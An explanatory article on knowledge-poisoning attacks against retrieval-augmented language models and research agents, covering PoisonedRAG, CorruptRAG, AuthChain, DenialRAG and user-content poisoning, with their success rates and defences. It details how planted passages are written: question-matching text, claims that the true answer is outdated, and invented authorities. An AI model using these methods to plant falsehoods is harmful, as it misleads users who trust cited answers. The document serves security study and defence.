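# Poisoned retrieval passages that make grounded language models confidently wrong

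## How a grounded model answers, and where caution is built in

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages relevant to a question before answering it. The passages come from a corpus, which may be a company's files, Wikipedia or the open web. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing Search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews among the products that work this way. Engineers call such a model "grounded" because its answers are based on text that a reader can look up. An attacker who plants a few false passages in the corpus can make the model give a false answer of the attacker's choosing, often with more confidence than the model had without them.

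### Why models retrieve

Without retrieval, a language model answers from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can produce from its trained weights. Researchers call this a closed-book answer, and one written using retrieved passages an open-book answer. Closed-book answers go out of date and lack detail on topics the training text barely covered, and the model tends to fill the gaps with invented facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts, and all were wrong.

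Part of their explanation is statistical. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the trained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The rest of their explanation is about incentives. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well does best by guessing.

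Retrieval gives a language model outside text to draw on when it answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method by connecting a text generator with 400 million parameters to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, a test built from real Google queries, the combined system got 44.5% of answers exactly right, compared with 34.5% for a model with 11 billion parameters that answered without retrieval.

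In another experiment, more relevant to poisoning, Lewis and colleagues listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They asked the same model who held each one, first with the older copy of Wikipedia and then with the newer. The model named about 70% of the leaders correctly with the copy from the matching year, but at most 12% with the copy from the wrong year. Replacing the documents changed the answers without any retraining. Lewis and colleagues counted it as an advantage that this kind of memory is "human-writable". That property does help keep a system current, but an attacker uses it too.

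### From question to cited answer

The running example is the question "What is the name of Manchester United's stadium?", from *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025). The correct answer is Old Trafford.

Before anyone types the question, the system splits its documents into short passages. Lewis and colleagues split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes tests with passages of 80 to 140 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. An encoder, which is a small neural network, then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers (384 in that study) arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

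When the question arrives, the retriever turns it into an embedding too and scores every passage against it. In the notation of Zou and colleagues, the score of a passage *T* for a question *Q* is

$$S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T)),$$

where *f* stands for the encoders and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Older methods such as BM25 score shared words instead, and, as the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, many systems combine the two. Either way the score expresses how well a passage fits the question. Whether the passage is true does not enter into it.

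The retriever keeps the *k* best passages, usually a small number. Some systems then rerank them. In the pipeline that *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes, a language model reorders the passages by relevance and the system drops the weakest, cutting eight to five in one configuration and five to three in another. The remaining passages go into the prompt with the question, often with their source and date, and the model is instructed to answer from them and cite a passage for each claim. For the stadium question, the prompt might hold three passages on the club, one on its history and perhaps an irrelevant one on the cricket ground of the same name. The model replies "Old Trafford" and cites an article on the club.

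Soudani and colleagues assume that the retrieved text is true. An attacker could make that assumption false by adding a passage to the corpus that says Manchester United play their home matches at Wembley, the national stadium in London. This is a poisoned passage, and Wembley is the target answer. If the passage is among the *k* best, the model receives it in the same form as the unpoisoned ones.

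### Scoring confidence

The model will sometimes be wrong even without an attacker, so builders of these systems try to estimate how far they can trust each answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) divides the methods for doing this into three families.

Token probability uses numbers the model already computes. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If "Old" gets 0.90 and "Trafford" gets 0.98, the answer scores 0.88. Long answers tend to score lower because each extra token reduces the product, so many methods use a per-token average instead. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and measures the probability that it labels the answer "True".

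Measuring agreement among samples requires no access to the model's internals. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its sampling, and measures how much the answers differ. Counting different wordings as different answers would exaggerate the doubt, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, first group the samples by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. The researchers then compute the entropy, a standard measure of spread, over the groups. Ten samples that all name Old Trafford have a semantic entropy of zero, however they are worded. Five for Old Trafford and five for Wembley give 0.69, the natural logarithm of two. The method detects answers that vary arbitrarily between tries but, as Farquhar and colleagues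 say, does not help with a model that is wrong in the same way every time.

Stated confidence is the simplest kind to obtain, because the model writes a number such as "95%" when prompted. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that for chat models of that time, including GPT-4 and Claude, these numbers usually matched how often the answers were correct better than the token probabilities did, which training on human preferences seems to have distorted. In practice, methods from different families are combined. One method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the majority answer from several samples, then averages the confidence stated in the samples that gave that answer.

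### Judging the scores

A confidence score can be good in two quite different respects. Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual share of correct answers: of a hundred answers given at 80% confidence, about eighty should be right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). As *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) sets it out, one sorts the *N* answers into bins *B* of similar confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each:

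$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{Acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{Conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Say a model gives fifty answers at 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives fifty at 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 points and zero, so the ECE is their average, 10 points. Real figures can be much worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, the voting recipe had an ECE of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of question and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training reduced these to 9.7 and 18.2.

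AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, Farquhar and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for ordinary entropy over token sequences.

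A model can score perfectly on one measure and no better than chance on the other. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, it has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help decide which answers to hold back.

### Where the pipeline acts on doubt

Declining to answer is called abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, gives three reasons to abstain: the available information doesn't answer the question, the model is not confident, or answering would conflict with human values. Question-answering systems mostly rely on the first two.

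One option is to let the model decide whether to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose telling it to answer only when it is more than *t* confident, with a penalty of *t*/(1−*t*) points for an error, one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the guess has more than a 90% chance of being right. Models follow such instructions unevenly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Rewording the prompt fixed much of this. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters barely reacted to the stated threshold, even when the prompt gave them the probability that their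 answer was correct.

Alternatively, the threshold can sit outside the model, in ordinary code that withholds the answer if its score is below a cut-off. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) shows how to choose the cut-off. The operator takes a set of questions with known answers, estimates the error rate each possible cut-off would allow, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive cut-off that still meets the target. With high probability, the error rate among the answers the system returns will then meet the target, provided that later questions and passages resemble those used to choose the cut-off.

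Escalation uses the same comparison but passes doubtful questions to a larger model or a person. Its appeal is lower cost. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), a study of automated scoring in education, a small Claude model handled the easy decisions and sent the rest to a large one, which cut the cost by 76% compared with using the large model throughout. The same arrangement with two Gemini models did measurably worse than the large model alone, because the small model's confidence was too weak a predictor of its errors. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that several families of very small models had almost zero token entropy whether their answers were right or wrong, so no entropy threshold could separate the two.

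The remaining safeguard, the groundedness check, tests whether the retrieved passages support the answer, regardless of confidence. Cloud providers sell it ready-made. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, scores each response against the retrieved text and blocks those below a threshold that the customer sets. Google's version returns a support score, which, according to Google Cloud's *CheckGroundingResponse*, rises with the fraction of claims that the provided facts support. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* likewise defines an ungrounded statement as one that departs from the source material.

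All of these take the source as given. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) points out that a response can therefore be correct but ungrounded, if it is true but the passages don't support it, or "grounded but incorrect if the source itself is wrong". If a model reads the planted passage and answers "Wembley", its answer is grounded but incorrect.

### Misses, instructions and falsehoods

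Retrieval can fail in different ways that need different remedies. In a simple miss, the passage with the answer never reaches the prompt. The retriever may rank it too low, or the answer may have been cut in two when the documents were split, before any search began. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tracks that second kind of loss separately. The model then has to rely on parametric knowledge or abstain. Lewis and colleagues found that their system still got 11.8% of Natural Questions right when no retrieved passage held the answer. Much of the caution in these pipelines suits this case well. For example, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends retrieval to hospitals partly because it allows "safer refusal when evidence is absent".

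In a prompt injection attack, the attacker plants instructions for the model, for example to output "Wembley" whenever somebody asks for Manchester United's stadium. Such an instruction looks odd in an encyclopedia article. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors caught injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms. Microsoft sells a shield against instructions hidden in documents as a separate tool from its groundedness detection.

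A planted falsehood contains no commands, so a filter that searches for them will not find it. The Wembley passage only makes a claim about a football club, in the style of the other passages about that club. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore separate knowledge poisoning from attacks that exploit instructions in retrieved text. Some attackers do plant passages that carry commands, and the survey classes these as poisoning because the attacker first acts on the corpus. By that count, 42 of the 64 attack papers it covers are about poisoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that detecting injected prompts does not by itself stop a poisoned corpus, and they call for checks on where a document comes from before the system admits it.

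## How a few planted passages get retrieved and produce a chosen answer

Zou and colleagues described the first attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG, in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Most later attacks keep its set-up and benchmarks and try to improve on its results.

### What the attacker controls

The attacker picks a set of questions and a false answer for each. One example in the PoisonedRAG paper is "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", with Tim Cook as the target answer. The attacker can add a few passages per question to the corpus but cannot read the other passages, query the language model or see its weights.

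Zou and colleagues tested attackers with two levels of knowledge about the retriever. A black-box attacker has no access to it, while a white-box attacker has its parameters. The white-box setting is realistic when a product uses a public retriever, as NVIDIA's ChatRTX does by default.

Written as an optimisation problem, the attacker looks for the set of planted passages Γ that maximises

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\bigl(\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)) = R_i\bigr).$$

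Here *M* is the number of targeted questions, *Q* is a question, *R* is its target answer and 𝒟 is the corpus. ℰ is the set of *k* passages that the retriever returns once the planted ones are in the corpus. The indicator 𝕀 is 1 when the model's answer matches the target and 0 otherwise, so the quantity to maximise is the attack success rate.

Zou and colleagues worked out two conditions that a planted passage has to meet, rather than optimising its text directly against the model. The usual way to do that is to follow the model's gradients, which requires the weights, takes a lot of computation for a large model, and often yields text that works on one model and fails on others.

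### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Each planted passage is designed to meet two conditions. For retrieval, it must rank among the *k* best passages for the question. For generation, it must lead the model to give the target answer when it is the only context. The reasoning is that a passage that works alone is also more likely to work among others.

A planted passage must be retrieved and also lead the model to the chosen answer, and these aims can conflict. A copy of the question is the text most similar to it, but it doesn't contain an answer. A fluent false claim contains the answer but may rank too low to be retrieved if its wording is far from the question's. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each passage from two parts, one that matches the question and one that states the false claim.

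The baselines in the paper show what happens when an attack meets only one of the conditions. Each baseline planted five passages per question among those of Natural Questions, and the retriever returned five:

| What the planted text contains | Share of the five retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | 99% | 1% |
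| Random characters tuned to the language model | 0% | 2% |
| The false claim only | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts (PoisonedRAG, black-box) | 96% | 97% |

Passages that only match the question rarely produce the chosen answer, even when they fill the whole prompt. Text tuned only to sway the language model never gets retrieved, so it has no effect. The false claim without the matching part does fairly well, because a claim about a topic tends to share words with questions about it, but its success depends on the questions. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, the claim alone took 99% of the retrieved places and produced the chosen answer every time. On MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions, it took 36% of the places and produced the chosen answer for 57% of the questions.

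### Results with five passages per question

The Natural Questions dataset has 2.7 million Wikipedia passages, HotpotQA has 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO has 8.8 million passages from web pages found through Bing. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions from each dataset and had GPT-4 invent a false answer to each one. Without an attack, their default model, Google's PaLM 2, answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, respectively.

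The attack success rates below are for five planted passages per question, *k* = 5, and an attacker with no knowledge of the retriever. All the models date from 2023 or earlier.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
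| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

Knowing the retriever's parameters made little difference. With PaLM 2, the white-box attack matched the black-box attack's 97% success rate on Natural Questions and did slightly worse than it on HotpotQA, at 94%. Corpus size also mattered little. When Zou and colleagues planted the passages among 21 million from Wikipedia, the black-box attack still succeeded on 94% to 100% of questions. The five planted passages only have to outrank the few others that are close to the same question.

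These rates need some care, though, because five planted passages and *k* = 5 leave almost no room for anything else. On HotpotQA every retrieved passage was a planted one. The model was then choosing between its parametric knowledge and five passages that all gave the same false answer, with no true passage to set against them. Zou and colleagues also measured what happens when the prompt mixes planted and unpoisoned passages:

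| Planted passages among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single planted passage among four ordinary ones still succeeded about half the time. In one of the paper's examples of a failed attack, GPT-4 correctly named William Chatterton Dix as the writer of the carol "What Child Is This?" because an unpoisoned passage contained his name. In another, all the retrieved passages were planted, but the false text about a chemical ion also mentioned the ion's real name, acetate, and GPT-3.5 answered with that.

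More complex systems were somewhat harder to attack. Self-RAG trains the model to judge the text it retrieves, and CRAG adds a component that grades the passages' relevance. The attack succeeded on 73% to 87% of questions against Self-RAG and 74% to 78% against CRAG. Zou and colleagues attribute the attack's success to the planted passages being relevant, which is what these systems check. Against an agent that searches in several steps before answering, the success rate fell to 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets.

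The attack also rarely affected questions it did not target. Among 1,000 such questions, the retriever returned a planted passage for 0.3%, and none of the answers changed. An operator who monitors accuracy on a general set of test questions would therefore be unlikely to notice the attack.

### The defences in the PoisonedRAG paper

Zou and colleagues tried four defences. One has a language model reword the question before the search, so that planted text written for the original wording might rank lower. Rewording reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions, from 99% to 93% on HotpotQA and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.

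Another defense filters passages by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Here GPT-4 wrote the planted claims, which read normally, so a threshold strict enough to catch most of them also removed a large share of the genuine passages. Deleting exact duplicates had no effect because the planted passages were all worded differently.

The remaining defence is to retrieve more passages, so that unpoisoned ones outnumber the planted ones. At *k* = 50, five planted passages make up a tenth of the context. The attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions, and the success rate rose again when the attacker planted more passages. Longer contexts also take more compute to process.

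### From five passages to one

In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (April 2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues objected that attackers can rarely plant enough passages to outnumber those with the correct answer. They looked at the top five passages for 50 Natural Questions queries in an unpoisoned system. For most queries, fewer than three contained the correct answer, so five planted passages would outnumber them. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses only one planted passage per question, but it assumes that the attacker knows the correct answer, which they can usually get by asking the system beforehand.

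CorruptRAG works by presenting the correct answer as outdated. For the stadium question, an attacker would write a passage acknowledging that many sources name Old Trafford but claiming that newer information points to Wembley. The four true passages beside it then look like the old sources it describes. The attack succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions across the three question sets and four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83% when limited to one passage and run without knowledge of the retriever.

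Retrieving more passages to outnumber the planted one helped much less against CorruptRAG than against PoisonedRAG. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed about the same when *k*, the number of passages retrieved, rose from 5 to 30. On Natural Questions, a strengthened version of this defence cut the success rate of one-passage PoisonedRAG from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from about 96% to about 80%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a language-model detector, which caught 95% of passages containing injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, and wrongly flagged a fifth of the clean ones.

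*One Shot Dominance* (Findings of EMNLP 2025) introduced AuthChain, an attack that plants a single passage. The passage covers every person, place and relation in the question, so it looks like a fuller answer than genuine passages that each hold one piece. To seem authoritative, it also attributes the false answer to a suitable institution and gives a recent date. Averaged over six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, AuthChain succeeded on 87% of HotpotQA questions, 82% of MS-MARCO and 78% of Natural Questions. One-passage PoisonedRAG averaged 60%, 45% and 56% on the same models.

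A separate experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of authority. It used 118 HotpotQA questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval, and mixed true documents with copies that had the answer replaced. When three quarters of the documents were correct, the plain false copies misled GPT-4o on 2.5% of questions. Adding invented endorsements and dates to the false copies raised that to 46%. This is stronger evidence of authority's effect than the overall success rates, because the number of true documents and the false answer stayed the same.

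*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) combined the two devices. Its planted passage is a short story in which people used to accept one answer, an invented discovery or review overturned it, and several authorities now agree on another. Against four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 86% to 91% of Natural Questions, 74% to 80% of HotpotQA and 61% to 63% of MS-MARCO. It matched or beat CorruptRAG and AuthChain in all twelve combinations of model and question set, though by at most four points on MS-MARCO.

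The corpora in this study were very small, however. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, which made up nearly half the index. The retriever returned at least one planted passage for every question, sometimes one written for a different question. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, it returned one for only 66% of questions, and the attack success rate was lowest there. The results are therefore better evidence of what a model does with a planted passage than of how often a retriever would find one. They also come from single runs, and the compared attacks were not always tested on the same questions.

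Once a passage is in the prompt, a higher rank seems to matter less than the passage's content. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG got a planted passage ranked first for 90% of questions and ToxicRAG for 47%, yet on Llama 3 8B PoisonedRAG succeeded on 32% and ToxicRAG on 88%.

### Results on newer models

Most of the results above come from older models. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) tested five one-passage attacks on eight models in August 2026, the newest being GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. They set *k* = 5 and sampled 100 questions from each of the three sets, keeping only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, so each successful attack replaced a right answer. Their own attack uses a passage that states the correct answer and presents it as a common mistake. The table gives success rates in percent for Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, in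 that order.

| Attack, one passage each | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 33 / 44 / 25 | 55 / 66 / 40 | 46 / 46 / 30 | 49 / 46 / 35 |
| AuthChain | 51 / 67 / 38 | 60 / 72 / 57 | 38 / 47 / 29 | 48 / 49 / 36 |
| CorruptRAG | 44 / 57 / 36 | 82 / 91 / 80 | 76 / 91 / 69 | 60 / 49 / 46 |
| DenialRAG | 55 / 61 / 41 | 69 / 77 / 62 | 44 / 44 / 31 | 60 / 49 / 48 |
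| Direct injection | 41 / 59 / 36 | 92 / 99 / 91 | 54 / 57 / 53 | 34 / 35 / 43 |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5.2 gave the target answer more often than the older GPT-4o under every attack and on every question set. GPT-5.5 resisted invented authorities better than GPT-5.2 did, but the claim that the known answer is outdated still worked on 69% to 91% of questions. DeepSeek-V4-flash's rates varied the least of the four models, from 34% to 60%. A test with only one kind of planted passage could make the same model look fairly robust or almost defenceless, depending on the kind.

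Zhurekbay and colleagues also removed parts of their passage one at a time. Removing the denial of the correct answer lowered the success rate by 17 points on average, more than removing any other part. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided naming the correct answer because doing so might lead the model to give it, and the acetate example shows that this can happen. The risk seems to depend on whether the passage also gives a reason to reject that answer.

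The same attack can have very different success rates in different studies. With GPT-4o, the version of CorruptRAG in the table succeeded on 85% to 89% of questions in its original paper, but on 36% to 57% in the table. AuthChain fell from 81–88% to 38–67% on the same model. All three studies used the same question sets, a retriever from the same family and *k* = 5. The differences probably come from the choice of questions, the instructions given to the model and the wording of the generated passages, so it is safer to compare attacks within a study than across studies.

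In September 2026, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues spread a false claim over several documents in *InceptionRAG*, so that none of them contained all of it. The model combines the pieces and reasons its way to the target answer. They report success above 80% on three datasets and three models, and found that stronger reasoning made models more vulnerable. Such an attack would be hard to catch by examining passages one by one.

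### What the benchmarks assume

Most of these experiments index each planted text whole and pass the retrieved texts straight to the model. Many working systems split documents and rerank the results. Nie, Li and colleagues added both steps in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (June 2026) and repeated the PoisonedRAG attack on six models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max. The attack succeeded on 84% to 93% of questions without the extra steps and on 12% to 17% with them.

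Splitting a document can separate the part that matches the question from the part that carries the claim. When documents were split into 128-character pieces, the highest-scoring piece of a PoisonedRAG document typically had about a third of the whole document's similarity score. The reranker scores the question and a passage together, and it ranks passages higher when they are coherent and answer the question directly.

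This protection failed against an attacker who planned for it. Nie and colleagues wrote documents in which each piece makes sense alone and scores well with a reranker, and the attack's success rate returned to 89–96%. Unlike PoisonedRAG's attacker, theirs needs a public reranker similar to the one in the target system, or at least access to its scores. When they left the reranker out of the optimisation, success against GPT-4o on Natural Questions fell from 92% to 56%.

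Splitting documents is also less effective against short planted text. *Confundo* (2026) points out that earlier attacks work when documents are short enough to avoid being split. A planted question with a claim of about 30 words would easily fit in the 100-word pieces that Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into, so only a system that uses much smaller pieces would break it up.

The scoring can also overstate how well an attack works, because most of the papers count a success whenever the target answer appears anywhere in the model's reply. In one case that Zou and colleagues discuss, a planted passage credited John Williams with the music of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe". GPT-4 repeated this and then correctly named Andrew Lloyd Webber as the real composer, but the automatic score still counted a success. When people read the answers, the attack's success rate against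 GPT-4 on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92%.

That gap is small, but it could be larger for attacks such as CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, whose passages name both answers. A model that mentions the disagreement and rejects the false answer would count as fooled. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) separated mentioning the target answer from endorsing it, and compared replies to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without a defence. The best defence depended on which criterion they used. Some defences also introduced target answers on questions that had none before, which an overall success rate hides.

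The attacker is also assumed to know the question in advance, but the exact wording matters little. When *One Shot Dominance* tested reworded questions, AuthChain's success rate fell by at most six percentage points and sometimes rose. Earlier conversation mattered more. After three rounds of related discussion, the success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 90% to 61% on HotpotQA and by 17 to 20 points on the other two datasets, perhaps because the discussion contained support for the correct answer.

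Nearly all the questions have short factual answers, such as a name, a date or a number, which makes success easy to score. PoisonedRAG also reversed verdicts in a fact-checking task with 97% success, but that task has only three possible answers. *One Shot Dominance* does not test reasoning tasks, open-ended questions, or specialised collections whose owners check new documents. A request to compare two treatments or summarise a dispute has no single answer to replace, so these results are weak evidence of how far one passage could influence the reply.

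In every experiment, the researchers put the planted passages into the index themselves, so the results assume an attacker with write access. Zou and colleagues suggest that a real attacker could edit Wikipedia, publish a website or work inside the company that owns the documents. Lu and colleagues say their study does not cover whether a particular system would allow this. A 90% success rate on a fixed corpus is therefore the chance of a false answer once the passages are in the index.

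## Who can plant passages on the live web, and what has happened

The laboratory attacks, from PoisonedRAG onwards, assume the attacker can write to the corpus. On the open web almost anyone can, since sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia accept public contributions. Getting a model to read the planted text is harder, because a new page competes with everything else a search engine has indexed and the attacker doesn't know which searches the model will run.

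In May 2026, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech proposed adding a sentence to a page that AI tools already retrieve, so that an attacker doesn't have to get a new page to rank well. Their paper, *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, targets agents that turn one question into many web searches and write a report with citations from the results.

### The same editable pages keep coming up

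Zhang and colleagues ran 176 questions through three open agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using Google results and the language model GPT-4o-mini. The questions fell into 11 groups, each asking about one topic in different words, such as antivirus software, brunch in Detroit or how to cancel Amazon Prime. The researchers chose topics where people tend to consult forums and manipulation could be profitable, so their figures don't apply to web questions in general.

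Pages from eight sites that publish users' own content, including Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of what the agents retrieved. Reddit supplied more than half of these pages for every agent. The agents also retrieved the same pages for differently worded questions, which helps an attacker most because someone who edits such a page doesn't have to guess how anyone will phrase the question. With each agent, at least ten of the 11 question groups had a user-written page that turned up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners.

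STORM retrieved 48 recurring user-written pages for questions about Comcast's Xfinity internet service, but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements.

For the commercial products, the researchers could see only which pages the final reports cited. User-written pages accounted for 12.1% of the 5,157 citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research, and some recurred in every group. OpenAI's Deep Research cited three such pages in 176 reports, or 0.4% of its citations. Outsiders can't tell whether it retrieves few of these pages or retrieves many and doesn't cite them.

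### Retrieved, cited and named

For each topic, Zhang and colleagues invented a product or business and had GPT-4o-mini write a recommendation for it, which they cut to about 13 words. The one for Mexican food near Austin recommended a restaurant called "Sol Azteca". They posted nothing online. Their software sat between the agent and the search engine and added the recommendation to the end of the chosen page's search snippet, typically about 25 words long, whenever a search returned that page. If no search returned it, the agent's search results were unchanged.

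An agent can retrieve the edited page without citing it, and can cite it without naming the invented business. These are the rates with one edited page per topic:

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the edited page | 61% | 76% | 57% |
| Report cited the page | 61% | 55% | 34% |
| Report named the invented entity | 31% | 37% | 22% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that retrieved the page | 51% | 49% | 38% |

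According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the planted text. In the results, that range is the share of reports that named the invented entity when the agent had retrieved the page. Across all questions, 22–37% of reports named it, and none did when the agent had not retrieved the page.

The agents differed because they handle search results differently. Co-STORM copies every snippet into its working notes, so it cited the edited page whenever a search returned it. OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text most similar to each section of its report, which filtered out some of the planted sentences. Editing three pages per topic instead of one raised the overall naming rates to between 33% and 46%.

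The topic mattered at least as much. Once STORM had retrieved the page, it named a fake roadside-assistance firm in every report but never named a fake cryptocurrency. Co-STORM named the firm in 67% of such reports and the cryptocurrency in 30%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new towing service fits easily into a discussion of alternatives to the motoring club AAA, while the model is less likely to accept an unknown coin as genuine. Most groups have only 11 questions, though, so a few different results would change these percentages considerably.

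Because 13 words are a large part of a short snippet, the researchers also gave the agents full Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long. They edited three threads per topic, planting about 130 words at the end of each. The planted text made up at most 4% of what an agent read, but 18% to 31% of all reports still named the invented entity.

Another test used 460 questions adapted from Reddit forums on supplements, many about substances that US regulators have not approved. Co-STORM retrieved the edited page for 21.5% of the questions and named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. The rate is lower than for most other topics, probably because the questions were more varied, but people might act on this advice.

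### How far the simulation carries over

A real attacker would face obstacles that the simulation leaves out. Moderators might delete the comment, or the search engine might take weeks to index it. The researchers also picked each page from the agent's own earlier runs on the same questions, whereas an outsider would have to run similar searches to find likely pages. But the researchers always put the planted text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off, and an attacker with a few fake accounts could vote a comment towards the top.

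The researchers did not attack the OpenAI and Google products, because that would have meant publishing false recommendations where real people could find them. The results therefore come from research systems running a small model from 2024. Gemini's citations show that it reads the kind of page an attacker could edit, but they don't show how a planted sentence would affect its answers.

Recommending Sol Azteca is also a milder failure than answering "Wembley" to the stadium question. "Best Mexican food near Austin" has no single right answer, and the model has no information about Sol Azteca that could contradict the snippet. In a Co-STORM report that Zhang and colleagues print, the invented restaurant appears after several real ones. Other reports came closer to a confident false answer, though the study did not measure confidence. One from OmniThink opened with Sol Azteca as its lead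 recommendation, and one from Co-STORM presented SilverPath, a dating app that doesn't exist, as the top choice for divorced men over 50.

### Defences and their cost

The simplest defence is to drop user-written sites. Zhang and colleagues removed the eight sites from Co-STORM's search results, which rules out any attack through those sites. Co-STORM didn't search more to make up for the lost results, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and cited 12.9 sources instead of 14.9. The reports' average score, as graded by a language model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

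The abstract says that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 points is weak evidence. The researchers argue that the grader mostly rewards good synthesis and that losing first-hand experience would hardly affect its scores. That's plausible, since someone who wants to know how hard it is to cancel Xfinity may well learn more from former customers than from Comcast, but the researchers didn't test it. Blocking also does nothing about small forums, personal blogs and other writable sites that aren't on the list.

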